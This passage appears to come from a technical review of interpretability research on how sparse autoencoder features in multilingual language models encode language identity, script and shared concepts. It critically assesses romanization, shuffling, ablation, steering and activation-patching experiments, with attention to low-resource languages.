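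In training Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues penalised features that fire often, and they report that an aggressive version of the penalty eliminates all features that fire on more than 10% of tokens. This frequency is measured over the whole mixture of languages. If English supplies half of the text, an English identity feature would fire on about half of all tokens, so the penalty would suppress it or break it up. A Yoruba identity feature could fire on every Yoruba token and still be far below the limit. The SAE could thus end up with identity features for small languages and none for English, regardless of how the model represents these languages.

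The random seed also affects the counts. Peng and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs that differed only in their seed learned different features. Cohere Labs used one seed, one dictionary size and one layer. The four Tiny Aya versions, each with its own SAE, had similar totals, which suggests that the overall number of language-specific features is fairly stable. Counts for single languages are probably less stable, because a different seed could easily add or remove a language's only specific feature. McDougall and colleagues released SAEs with several seeds for one combination of size and sparsity, so researchers could measure how much the count for each language varies.

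### Dictionaries retrained on multilingual text

The most direct way to find out what a dictionary trained on English misses is to train a second one on multilingual text and change nothing else. *Multilingual Steering by Design* did this for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. One set of SAEs was trained on English Wikipedia, and the other on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in 21 languages, including Tibetan and Maltese. The paper describes corpora of 2.1 billion tokens, but its training settings of 30,000 steps with 4,096 tokens each come to only about 123 million.

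Each language in the multilingual set has about 5.9 million tokens. A concept that appears on one token in 10,000 would occur about 590 times in Tibetan and 12,300 times across all the languages. A Tibetan-only feature would still have only about 1/21 as many examples as a feature shared by all the languages, but in the English set it would have almost none.

The researchers compared the two sets by how well their features could steer a model into a chosen language. In Gemma, the multilingual SAEs did better on every reported measure for both translation and summaries. In Llama, the gains were smaller, and there was no clear gain in how often the output was in the right language. This is decent evidence that the training text affects which language features an SAE learns. However, the main results are averages over 20 languages, most of which have plenty of text, so they are weak evidence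 about Tibetan or Maltese in particular.

Better steering doesn't establish that an SAE has more Tibetan features, because its existing ones may instead be cleaner. The researchers released both sets of SAEs, so anyone could apply the scores for language-specific and shared features to each and compare the counts. Both sets were trained on the same model, so a large difference for Tibetan would show how much the count depends on the SAE's training text.

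### Reconstruction error by language

If an SAE lacks the features for a language, it should reconstruct that language's activations badly. The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared distance of the activations from their mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}$. It splits neatly by language:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu} \rVert^2} = \sum_L w_L\,\text{FVU}_L$$

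Here $w_L$ is the share of the total variance that comes from language $L$. Tiny Aya's Global SAE explains 95% of the variance, so its FVU is 5%. If 61 languages contributed equally to the variance, the FVU could be 50% for Yoruba and about 4.3% for each of the others, and the overall FVU would still be 5%.

Averaging over a natural mixture of text makes failures on low-resource languages even harder to detect. McDougall and colleagues evaluated their SAEs on about 2.1 million tokens from the same distribution as the training text. A language with a 0.01% share would contribute about 210 of those tokens, so an SAE could fail on it completely without visibly changing the average.

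No one seems to have published reconstruction error by language for any of these SAEs. The closest figures are in *Language Defaults Before Content*, which measured fidelity on translation and reading-comprehension prompts in many languages. Fidelity is one minus the length of the error divided by the length of the activation. Depending on the layer, it was 0.90 to 0.96 for Gemma Scope 2, 0.45 to 0.73 for the Qwen SAEs and 0.26 to 0.55 for Llama Scope. At 0.26, the error is about three quarters as long as the activation. The paper found no feature in Llama Scope that was exclusive to one language, and sensibly treated this as a limit of the SAEs rather than of Llama.

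These figures don't show that the SAEs are worse in low-resource languages. The figures combine all the prompts and cover only the last token of each, which is a fixed part of the template such as a colon. An SAE might reconstruct that token badly in English too.

A language's own FVU could also be misleading if one direction dominates the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) separates the error along that direction from the error in everything else. If the SAE reconstructs the dominant direction almost perfectly and that direction accounts for a share $w_1$ of the variance, the FVU of the rest is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the total FVU. With $w_1$ at 80%, a total FVU of 5% would mean that the SAE misses 25% of the remaining variance. For a related reason, the Qwen team removed extremely large activations before training, and found them mostly at the first token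 of a sequence.

The choice of mean raises a similar problem for languages. Yoruba activations may lie far from the mean over all languages, and a single language-identity feature could account for most of that distance. The SAE would then score well on Yoruba against the overall mean without distinguishing one Yoruba word from another. Using the Yoruba mean instead would remove this advantage and show how well the SAE captures the differences between Yoruba tokens, which is where any concepts would be.

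With that correction, a low error for Yoruba would make it unlikely that the SAE misses much of what the model represents in the language. A shortage of Yoruba concept features would then more likely come from the model. The small part of the variance that the SAE misses can still matter, so it would help to measure how much worse the model predicts Yoruba text when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. McDougall and colleagues already do this for their whole mixture of text.

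A high error would make the Yoruba counts untrustworthy, but the cause could be either too little Yoruba text in the SAE's training data or Yoruba activations too disorganised for a few features to describe. Retraining the SAE with more Yoruba text would help distinguish these explanations. If the error fell and new Yoruba concept features appeared, the first count was too low. The six Tiny Aya languages missing from the existing SAEs' training data would be a good place to try this, since the code is public.

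## Tests that change script, word order or surrounding language

Presenting the same sentences in a different form can distinguish features that counts alone cannot, such as a Hindi feature from a Devanagari feature. The table shows how four hypothetical features should respond.

| Invented feature | Hindi in Devanagari | Hindi in Latin letters | Marathi in Devanagari | Hindi with its words shuffled |
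|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari letters | Most tokens | Never | Most tokens | Most tokens |
| Hindi identity | Most tokens | Most tokens | Never | Most tokens |
| One Hindi word as spelled in Devanagari | That word | Never | Never | That word |
| Rain | Word for rain | Word for rain | Word for rain | Word for rain |

Shuffling the words does not change any of the four features. This test can only detect features that depend on grammar or on which words are adjacent.

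### Native and romanized text

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, by Aastha Verma, Anwoy Chatterjee and colleagues, covers the most languages of these tests. The team used the ICU Transliterator to convert the FLORES+ development sentences in Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Urdu, Russian, Bulgarian, Japanese, Chinese and Korean to Latin letters. One version kept diacritics, such as the bar over a long vowel, and another removed them. English and Spanish served as comparisons.

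They then searched for "language-associated units" in the feed-forward layers of Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. These units are either SAE features that pass the SAE-LAPE frequency rules or ordinary neurons that pass the older LAPE test. They ran the search on the native text and on each of the two romanized versions, and compared the resulting sets.

In Llama 3.2 1B, the units for native-script text and the units for romanized text typically had a Jaccard similarity below 0.3, whether the units were neurons or SAE features. Only Spanish, which already uses Latin letters, had a higher similarity. Removing the diacritics from romanized text also replaced many of the units. Romanized text had almost no units in common with English, so the model was not processing it as English either.

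Low overlap in the first layers is expected, because different scripts produce different tokens. But overlap stayed low in later layers too, with neuron overlap rising to about 0.3 around layer 9 and then no further, and SAE feature overlap low and flat throughout. Verma and colleagues conclude that the model represents different scripts in separate internal spaces, even when the language is the same.

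### What the low overlap covers

The measurement does not fully support this conclusion. The search selects units that distinguish languages, and a feature for Devanagari letters does this well when few languages in the sample use Devanagari. That feature necessarily stops firing when the letters are removed. The search leaves a feature for rain out of both sets because it fires at similar rates in every language.

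Suppose that 200 features fire on a Hindi text and 20 of them are language-associated. Romanizing the text replaces those 20 with 20 others and leaves the remaining 180 unchanged. The overlap of the language-associated sets is then 0, while the overlap of all active features is 180/220, or 0.82. Verma and colleagues' result is compatible with either almost complete sharing of concept features or no sharing at all.

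Repeating the search for each version of the text also lowers the overlap. A feature that fires in 99% of the Devanagari sentences and 97% of the romanized ones behaves almost identically in both, but the 98% rule excludes it from the romanized set.

English text is the same in all three runs, apart perhaps from a few accented names, yet the team found neurons that count as English-associated in the native run but not in the romanized one. These neurons can hardly have responded differently to English, so they must have dropped out because the other languages' text changed, which changes every entropy score and the cut-offs for neurons. Some of the turnover in the Hindi units probably has the same cause, and the English sets could have served as a baseline for it.

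The near-zero overlap with English is even weaker evidence. A unit that fired equally on English and romanized Hindi would be a poor marker of either language, so the search would be unlikely to pick it.

### Can the models read romanized text?

A model that cannot understand romanized Hindi would process it differently from Hindi in Devanagari. To address this possibility, Verma and colleagues repeated the main comparisons on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which still had low overlap. They also asked the models to translate sentences in native and romanized script into English after seeing eight examples. They scored the translations with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of a translation with that of a human one.

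| Language | Llama 3 8B, native | Llama 3 8B, romanized | Gemma 2 9B, native | Gemma 2 9B, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Bulgarian | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Marathi | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Bengali | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
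| Urdu | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Korean | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

They take the scores as proof that the models understand romanized text, and conclude that separate processing of scripts is a lasting trait, not a result of too little training data. This is convincing for Russian and Bulgarian but not for the other seven romanized languages, because most of their scores fall by more than half. The languages the models read badly once romanized include Marathi, Bengali and Urdu, which have the least text of the languages in the table.

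Marathi and Hindi are useful to compare because they share a script and were romanized with the same program. Llama 3 8B translates them almost equally well from Devanagari, but scores 0.42 on romanized Hindi and only 0.23 on romanized Marathi. The most likely reason is that people post far more Hindi than Marathi in Latin letters. The team wanted to rule out this kind of data shortage as an explanation.

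The overlap also rises with model size, averaging about 0.11 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.25 in Llama 3 8B. The larger model translates romanized text much better. An overlap of 0.25 is still low, but because the two models have similar designs, the increase suggests that low overlap is not a permanent feature of the architecture.

### Romanization that nobody types

The quality of the romanized text matters too. A Hindi speaker typing in Latin letters would write *samay* for "time", while a letter-by-letter conversion of the Devanagari usually gives *samaya*, with a final vowel that speakers don't pronounce. Urdu spelling leaves out most short vowels, so a letter-by-letter conversion leaves them out too. This may be why romanized Urdu scores so much lower than romanized Hindi, although the everyday spoken languages are very close. A general-purpose converter may also give Japanese characters their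 Chinese readings, which would make the sentence meaningless.

Verma and colleagues also looked at Dakshina, a collection of South Asian text with more natural romanizations, but only as a supplement, because its sentences are not translations of one another. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* argues that romanized text in general is largely synthetic and that models rarely see it. Romanizing a sentence therefore both changes its script and makes it unnatural.

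### One language with two scripts of its own

Serbian avoids this problem because its speakers write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed table converts one into the other without loss. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) used 30 short sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, in English and both Serbian scripts. He ran them through five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters and compared all the SAE features that fired on the last token, not only the language-associated ones.

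The features for the same Serbian sentence in Latin and Cyrillic script had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts. A sentence and its paraphrase in the same script scored about 0.54, so paraphrasing changed the features slightly more than switching scripts did. The similarity between scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest, while that of unrelated sentences fell from about 0.42 to 0.21. Because unrelated sentences scored almost as high in the smallest model, most of the similarity there did not come from shared meaning.

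Karne's first study used only 30 sentences, and Google's translation system produced the Serbian. The second, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, uses 300 FLORES+ sentences with professional translations, and native speakers checked the paraphrases. The table gives the average similarity over all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B. The SAEs have between 10 and 20 features active per token, so the last column shows how many features the two texts would share if 15 fired on each.

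| Texts compared | What differs | Jaccard similarity | Features in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Latin and in Cyrillic | Script | 0.73 | 13 of 15 |
| English and an English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 | 12 of 15 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 | 10 of 15 |
| English and a Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 | 8 of 15 |
| English and an unrelated Russian sentence | Script, language, wording and meaning | 0.13 | 3 of 15 |

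Script has the smallest effect of the properties in the table, nearly the opposite of the romanization result. The pattern also held in Gemma 3 1B and 12B, and in Llama 3.1 8B with a different set of SAEs. For this one language, then, most features that fire on a sentence depend little on its script.

Both sets of results can be right, because Verma and colleagues examined the small group of units that mark a language, while Karne examined everything that fires. Karne also read only the last token, which favours overlap because the model has seen the whole sentence by then and the token is usually a full stop in both scripts. Tokens in the middle of Serbian words would probably overlap less, because features for letters and word fragments would be more active there.

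Serbian is not a low-resource language either, and both of its scripts are common online. The result may not hold for a language whose second script rarely appears in the training text.

### Concept features that miss Serbian

Individual concept features can fail even when overlap is high. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* tests this on features whose automatic labels describe a meaning, such as a topic. Karne kept the features that fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it and checked whether they also fired on the Serbian translation.

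The features failed to fire on Serbian up to four times as often as on an English paraphrase of the same sentence, and the gap widened in later layers. Part of the gap exists because Karne chose features that fired in English and Russian, so he treats its size as an upper limit.

The difference between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this weakness, because neither script played a part in the selection. The features missed Cyrillic Serbian up to 1.35 times as often as Latin Serbian, although the words were identical. Karne links the failures to how much text of each kind the model probably saw in training. He did not know the actual amounts, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

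This experiment comes closest to testing whether concept features activate in languages with less text. Only some do, and script makes a modest difference even for features whose labels are unrelated to script. Running the same test on the two Kashmiri versions in FLORES+ would extend it to a language with far less data.

### When script information appears

Researchers can also look for script in the model's raw activations, without an SAE. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) compared 900 FLORES sentences in Hindi and Arabic with romanized versions of the same sentences. In Llama 3.1 8B, the original and romanized versions became easy to tell apart mainly in the later layers, where the activations for the two versions of a sentence also grew less alike.

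The near-chance accuracy they report for the early layers is odd, since the tokens themselves reveal the script. In another of their models, Aya Expanse 8B, the classifier was accurate at almost every layer. Their other two measures are better evidence for the late separation, which they showed in all four models.

They then took the average difference between the model's activations on native-script and romanized text at each layer and added it to the activations as the model generated text. Adding a moderate amount switched the output from Devanagari to Latin letters or back, and largely kept the meaning. A direction computed from Hindi and Arabic alone also turned Russian, Greek and Thai output into Latin letters. Steering away from Latin letters was less consistent, and sometimes pushed Polish towards Cyrillic and Indonesian towards Thai script.

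A direction taken from Hindi and Arabic also changes the script of Greek, which should not happen if script were inseparable from a language's identity. The model therefore seems to represent a broad distinction between Latin and non-Latin output that many languages share. All of the languages Gurgurov and colleagues tested have established romanizations, and they warn that languages rarely romanized in the training data may behave differently.

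### Languages that share a script

Comparing languages that share a script complements romanization, because a script feature should fire in every language that uses the script. Verma and colleagues report significant overlap between the language-associated units of such languages. Their non-Latin pairs are Hindi with Marathi and Russian with Bulgarian. The languages in each pair are also closely related, so the overlap could just as easily come from shared vocabulary and grammar as from shared letters.

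Hindi and Urdu would help to separate the two explanations, because they are very similar in speech but use different scripts. If the units follow the script, Hindi should overlap more with Marathi, which uses the same script, than with Urdu. If they follow the language, Hindi should overlap more with Urdu. Karne's comparison provides a partial answer. Serbian and Russian, which are related and were both written in Cyrillic, shared only 0.50 of their features, while Serbian written in two scripts shared 0.73. Having the same language therefore mattered more than having the same script, at least for the full set of active features.

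No one seems to have published a direct feature comparison of Hindi, Marathi and Nepali. The best evidence on Devanagari comes from single features, such as the one for Nepali verb endings in Tiny Aya. The Hindi features that Andrylie and colleagues found in the first five layers of Llama 3.2 1B are less clearly language-specific. They respond to postpositions, pieces of auxiliary verbs and Devanagari vowel marks. Marathi and Nepali use the same vowel marks, so some of these features would probably stop looking Hindi-specific if the sample included either language.

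In that model, the Hindi SAE features shift from spelling towards content in later layers. One in layer 10 fires on Pakistan and related history, and those in the last five layers respond more consistently to places and organisations. These features still might not fire on romanized Hindi, and nobody has tested whether they do.

### Shuffled words

Verma and colleagues also randomly shuffled the words in each sentence and searched for language-associated units again. This time the sets stayed largely the same. In Llama 3.2 1B, overlap with the original sets was often above 0.7 for Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and the Cyrillic languages. For several Latin-script languages, the SAE features overlapped somewhat less, while the neurons stayed stable. Results in the two larger models were similar.

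They infer that the units depend on letters and words more than on sentence structure. The inference is reasonable but weak, because a language-identity feature that fires on nearly all Hindi text should also keep firing when the text is shuffled. The test therefore cannot distinguish a feature for Hindi from one for the Devanagari script, the distinction that matters most here.

The method may also partly explain the high scores for Chinese, Japanese and Thai. These languages do not put spaces between words, and the description of the procedure mentions no tool for finding word boundaries. If the program split the sentences at spaces, it left text in these languages almost unchanged. Korean and Russian do use spaces, so their high overlap needs another explanation, and their distinctive letters are a good one.

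The lower overlap among Latin-script languages fits this. A feature can identify Thai from a single letter but may need a short run of words to tell Spanish from Portuguese, and shuffling breaks up those runs. Yoruba would be an interesting case because of its dotted letters.

### What the surviving units encode

Verma and colleagues tried to predict properties of each language, such as its family, grammar and sound system, from the average activation of each language-associated unit. Units that were language-associated in both native and romanized text predicted these properties better than units that were language-associated in only one script. Language family was predictable from early layers, while sound systems became predictable mainly in the last layers.

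A minority of language-associated units seem to follow something deeper than spelling, but the evidence is thin. The romanization experiment had only 11 languages, and if the predictions used the same ones, each was tested on two or three. The team also recorded each unit's best score over many properties, which inflates the scores for every group of units. The ranking of the groups is therefore more reliable than the scores themselves.

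They also changed the neurons' activations while the model ran, to see which neurons it needs. For the groups from the romanization test, they replaced the activations on Hindi text with the averages from English, and vice versa. For the groups from the shuffling test, they set the activations to zero. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is low when the model predicts text well. A ratio of 2 means that the change doubled perplexity.

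| Neurons changed | Language | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native script only | Hindi | 0.31 | 7.74 | 0.68 |
| Native script only | English | 1.50 | 0.82 | 5.21 |
| Native and romanized | Hindi | 1.05 | 1.06 | 2.23 |
| Native and romanized | English | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Normal and shuffled order | Hindi | 2.79 | 4.35 | 1.11 |
| Normal and shuffled order | English | 1.12 | 0.93 | 3.05 |

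In the Llama models, neurons specific to the native script have large effects, while those that survive romanization have little effect. The paper's abstract states that generation depends most on units that are invariant to changes in surface form. This holds for some of the neurons that survive shuffling, but the romanization results mostly contradict it, and the paper's appendix concludes from them that neurons tied to script matter most.

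The 1B model often switched from Hindi to fluent English in its outputs, so a fall in perplexity, as in the first row, does not necessarily mean that the model improved. The switch can explain the fall only if the team measured perplexity on the model's own output, because a model that has switched to English should predict a fixed Hindi text worse.

There are other reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The published ratios and differences together imply that the unaltered 1B model had a perplexity of about 2,350 on English, equivalent to choosing among 2,350 equally likely tokens at each step. That is far too high for ordinary English prose. In Gemma 2 2B, changing the same number of random neurons produced ratios from 0.15 to 3.15, so they are a poor baseline. The large effects in Llama 3 8B, where changing random neurons had little effect, are the most credible.

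The outputs are perhaps more informative than the ratios. Switching off neurons that survive shuffling made the Llama model produce Hindi words that began in Devanagari and ended in Latin letters. The Gemma model also mixed in Cyrillic and Arabic letters. Switching off random neurons did not cause this. The neurons that survive shuffling evidently help keep the script consistent within a word, as one would expect of script units that shuffling leaves alone. All these interventions were on neurons, so they do not establish that the corresponding SAE features do the same.

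### Nouns in a foreign sentence

A language feature that depended only on tokens would respond to a word the same way whatever came before it. Deng and colleagues tested this with sentences that end in a noun, such as one about a museum visit that ends in the word for "gallery". GPT-4o wrote five sentences per language. The team replaced each final noun with its equivalent in other languages, then measured the language features on the noun with and without the rest of the sentence.

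The Spanish features fired weakly on a French or Korean noun alone in every layer of Gemma 2 2B. They fired more strongly when Spanish text preceded the noun, though less than on a Spanish noun. The increase was larger in later layers, and larger for French nouns than for Korean ones. French features fired less on a French noun after Spanish text. Korean features also fired less on a Korean noun, but the drop was smaller. Tests with Japanese and Thai sentences, and with Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, had similar results.

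The Korean nouns are the most useful part of the experiment because they are written in Hangul, which gives a feature for the Latin alphabet or for Spanish word fragments nothing to respond to. The Spanish features still fire more on them, so these features must also depend on the language of the surrounding text. This is good evidence that at least some language features in well-resourced languages detect more than script or tokens.

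The experiment uses only five sentences per language. Some of the change could also come from the noun's position, because a noun on its own is at the start of the text, where a model's activations are often unusual, and a noun at the end of a sentence is not. Putting the same Korean noun after a French sentence and after a Spanish one would show how much of the increase depends on the sentence being in Spanish.

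*Qwen-Scope* reports similar evidence from model-generated text. Models sometimes switch to Chinese without being asked to. In all five models examined, the Chinese feature's pre-threshold score rose over the tokens leading up to the switch and peaked at the switch itself. The score perhaps rose early because the model was already preparing to write Chinese.

Neither experiment included a low-resource language. If Yoruba features behave the same way, they should also fire on the English names and technical terms in a Yoruba sentence, whereas a feature that responds only to Yoruba letters would not. Borrowed names make FLORES a poor test of shared meaning, but they could help distinguish language-identity features from script features.

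## Ablating, steering and transferring features

A feature can fire reliably on Yoruba text without the model using it. To find out whether a feature matters, researchers change its contribution to an activation while the model runs and see what happens to the output. Most have done this with language-identity features. Few experiments change shared concept features, although such experiments reveal more about what a low-resource language has in common with English.

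### Changing an activation

Deng and colleagues use directional ablation, which removes everything in the activation $\mathbf{x}$ that lies along a feature's direction. If $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ is that direction scaled to length 1, then

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{d}}\,\hat{\mathbf{d}}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{x}$$

The scalar $\hat{\mathbf{d}}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{x}$ is the activation's component along the direction. The subtraction sets this component to zero, and the model continues from $\mathbf{x}'$.

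Steering adds the direction instead. Andrylie and colleagues do this at every token:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\, z^{\max}\,\mathbf{d}$$

Here $z^{\max}$ is the highest strength the feature reached in their test corpora, and $\alpha$ sets the dose. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the feature.

Brinkmann and colleagues clamp a feature, which means setting its strength to a fixed value $c$ and leaving alone the part of the activation that the SAE cannot reconstruct. If $f(\mathbf{x})$ is the feature's normal strength on the token, this works out as

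$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \big(c - f(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{d}$$

With $c = 0$, clamping ablates the feature only where it fires.

These methods have very different effects on a token where the feature is inactive. Suppose a Yoruba identity feature, with a direction of length 1 and a maximum strength of 20, fires at 8 on a Yoruba token and not at all on an English one. Other features point partly the same way, so the activation's projection onto the direction is 9 on the Yoruba token and 1 on the English one.

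| Intervention | Change on the Yoruba token | Change on the English token |
|---|---|---|
| Directional ablation | −9 | −1 |
| Clamping to 0 | −8 | 0 |
| Steering with $\alpha = -0.2$ | −4 | −4 |
| Steering with $\alpha = 0.2$ | +4 | +4 |
| Clamping to 40 | +32 | +40 |

Any large enough change harms a model, so the harm from ablating or steering a feature is hard to interpret without a comparison. Researchers usually compare it with the effect of the same change on text in other languages, or with the effect of changing random features or making an equally large change in a random direction.

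### Removing language-identity features

Deng and colleagues removed the two highest-ranked features of each language, one layer at a time, in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They measured the change in cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the correct next token. The loss rose far more on text in the features' own language than on other text, although the increase varied a lot between layers. They left English out of this analysis, and none of the other nine languages is low-resource.

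The other languages serve as the control, so general damage to the model cannot explain the result. But this control doesn't measure how much removing any two frequently active features would raise the loss on the same text. That would require a random-feature control.

In some layers, removing both French features together raised the loss on French text by more than the sum of their separate effects, which Deng and colleagues call synergy. On Spanish and Japanese text, the combined effect was about equal to the sum. A simple explanation is that either feature is enough to mark the text as French for later layers, so most of the increase in loss appears only when both are removed.

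If language-specific features can substitute for one another, removing a fixed number of them understates their importance in languages that have more of them. In Llama 3.2 1B, Turkish and five other languages average about five times as many language-specific features as French. Removing two from each language could make Turkish look less dependent on these features than French, even if it is more dependent.

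Fragmented words also distort this comparison, because they spread the same total rise in loss over more tokens. Measuring the rise per sentence of parallel text would avoid this.

*LangFIR* repeated the ablation in Llama 3.1 8B with features it found without any multilingual data. The method takes 100 sentences in one language and 100 sequences of random tokens of similar length. It keeps the features that fire in every sentence and discards those that also fire in every random sequence, such as features for punctuation and spaces. Removing the top two remaining features in a layer raised the loss substantially only in the target language, and the increase was larger in later layers.

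English was the exception, with almost no change in most layers. The paper suggests that information specific to English is spread over many features and mixed with general concepts. This is consistent with the feature-based classifier failing to recognise English in Gemma.

These results also cast doubt on the finding in *Language Defaults Before Content* that Llama Scope has no feature exclusive to one language. *LangFIR* and Deng and colleagues found such features in the same SAEs by examining whole sentences rather than only a prompt's last token. The choice of token therefore probably explains why *Language Defaults Before Content* found none at least as well as SAE quality does.

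### Steering the output towards a language

Andrylie and colleagues intervened on all of a language's features in all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B at once. Suppressing the features ($\alpha = -0.2$) raised perplexity on the FLORES+ test sentences mainly in the targeted language. Amplifying them ($\alpha = 0.2$) changed perplexity little in the targeted language but could raise it sharply in others. As a baseline, they intervened on language-specific neurons in the same way, and suppression had weaker effects that were less confined to the targeted language. English was again an exception, as steering with its features had little effect.

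The intervention is larger for languages with more features. Suppressing Japanese subtracts 33 directions, while suppressing French subtracts only 11. The heatmaps therefore clearly show that the effects are selective, but they don't reliably show which language depends most on its features.

To test generation, they gave the model only the start-of-text token and generated 100 samples per setting. Steering increased the share of text in the target language. Larger values of $\alpha$ increased it further but also produced more incoherent text, according to a language model that graded the samples.

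The samples show that a model can write in a language without knowing it well. With German features added, the model wrote Python code that prints a German sentence about bathroom hygiene, with the wrong gender for "bathroom". If this happens in German, fluent-looking output would be even weaker evidence of competence in Yoruba.

*LangFIR* tested steering on a stricter task. The prompt asks the model to translate an English sentence into "a target language" without saying which, so only the steering can determine the language. The score is the fraction of outputs in the right language multiplied by BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The figures below are averages over twelve languages and three datasets.

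| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Difference of mean activations | 15.3 | 23.9 | 22.2 |
| *LangFIR* features | 15.5 | 26.6 | 23.4 |
| Naming the language in the prompt | 22.2 | 35.5 | 34.7 |

The difference between a language's mean activation and that of other languages works nearly as well as the selected features, so language identity is easy to find without an SAE. Naming the language works best on this task. In a second task, where the model has to read an English passage and answer questions about it in another language, naming the language mostly fails and steering works better.

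Without the random-token filter, accuracy fell by a factor of about 18, because features that fire on any text dominated the steering direction. Ten sentences were enough to choose the features, which would help with a language that has hardly any parallel text. But the twelve languages, which include Indonesian, Turkish and Czech, are mostly mid- to high-resource, and the paper describes low-resource languages as an open question.

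The filter also never compares a language with its relatives, so a feature that fires on both Zulu and Xhosa would be counted as a Zulu feature. Checking whether the chosen features also fire on text in related languages would identify these cases.

Deng and colleagues added a difference-of-means vector only on tokens where the top two identity features of the original language fired, so that the vector would not disturb other text. In 21 of 27 combinations of model and language, doing this in three layers produced continuations in the intended language more often than adding the vector to every token in a single layer. The six exceptions were all in Thai, Chinese or Arabic.

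None of these experiments measures how many concepts a language shares with others. One model might link every Yoruba word to the concept features it uses for English, while another might have learned only which letter sequences tend to follow one another in Yoruba. Both would need a signal that a text is in Yoruba, because the language changes which token is likely to come next. Removing that signal would raise the loss in both models, and adding it would make both write something that looks like Yoruba.

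### When a model commits to an output language

*Language Defaults Before Content* investigated at which layer a model settles on a language. The researchers took sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, such as Hindi into English and Kashmiri into English. They then used activation patching, copying the activation on the last prompt token from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. The controls were the activation from a different sentence, the average activation over all good runs, and the difference between the average activations of the good and bad runs.

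In Gemma 3 4B, copying had little effect before layer 15. By layer 16, copying from a good run that translated into English switched the output to English, and an unrelated sentence worked as well as the right one. At layer 17, copying from the right sentence began to work better than copying from an unrelated one, so by then the activation contained some information about the sentence's meaning. In a four-option reading test, copying from the right question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while copying from an unrelated question left accuracy near chance. The choice between other target languages came in later layers.

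| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content | Particular other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The order is the same in all three models, though the transition is more gradual in Llama. This order describes what is available at one token position, and the underlying computation may happen elsewhere.

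Unlike the other studies of output language, this one included languages with little text. When the model translated into Khmer, copying from a translation into Chinese switched at most 44% of outputs to Chinese, and copying from one into Hindi switched 42% to Hindi. The figures were 12% for Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% for Ukrainian to Russian. The researchers attribute the difference to the distance between the languages. Khmer's scarcer text could also contribute, but the comparison does not separate the two effects.

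Kashmiri was weaker still. Its translations scored only 0.13 on a quality measure that runs from 0 to 1, and all four donors switched the output together at layer 17. In one comparison, the researchers' program identified 91.8% of the Kashmiri translations as Hindi before any intervention. Some of these could have been misidentified if the model was writing Kashmiri in Devanagari, but the model may equally have drifted into Hindi, the better-known language.

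The researchers suggest that some failures in low-resource languages come from how and when a model selects its language, not only from missing knowledge. The Kashmiri result is consistent with this, but Kashmiri would also be easy to override if the model knew it poorly.

They then tried to reproduce the switch to English with SAE features. They chose three to seven features per layer and checked by hand that each matched its language. They subtracted the active features of the original language, added those of English, or did both. Copying whole activations resulted in 76% to 97% of outputs being in English, compared with 0% to 5% for the feature interventions. Using up to 100 features, a different dictionary size or four times the strength did not help.

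Two differences in set-up probably help explain why steering failed here but succeeded in other experiments. Andrylie and colleagues and *LangFIR* changed activations at many tokens rather than only at the end of the prompt. They also steered towards non-English languages, which have features that are easier to isolate. Adding the English features at every generated token would help show which difference explains the failure.

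For closely related languages, 50 SAE features in layers 24 and 25 captured more than 90% of the difference between Nynorsk and Swedish or between Ukrainian and Russian, yet adding them did not change the output language. Even copying the whole activation produced the target language in only 6% to 7% of outputs, compared with 0% to 3% without intervention. The features may therefore be good, with the choice of language depending on other tokens.

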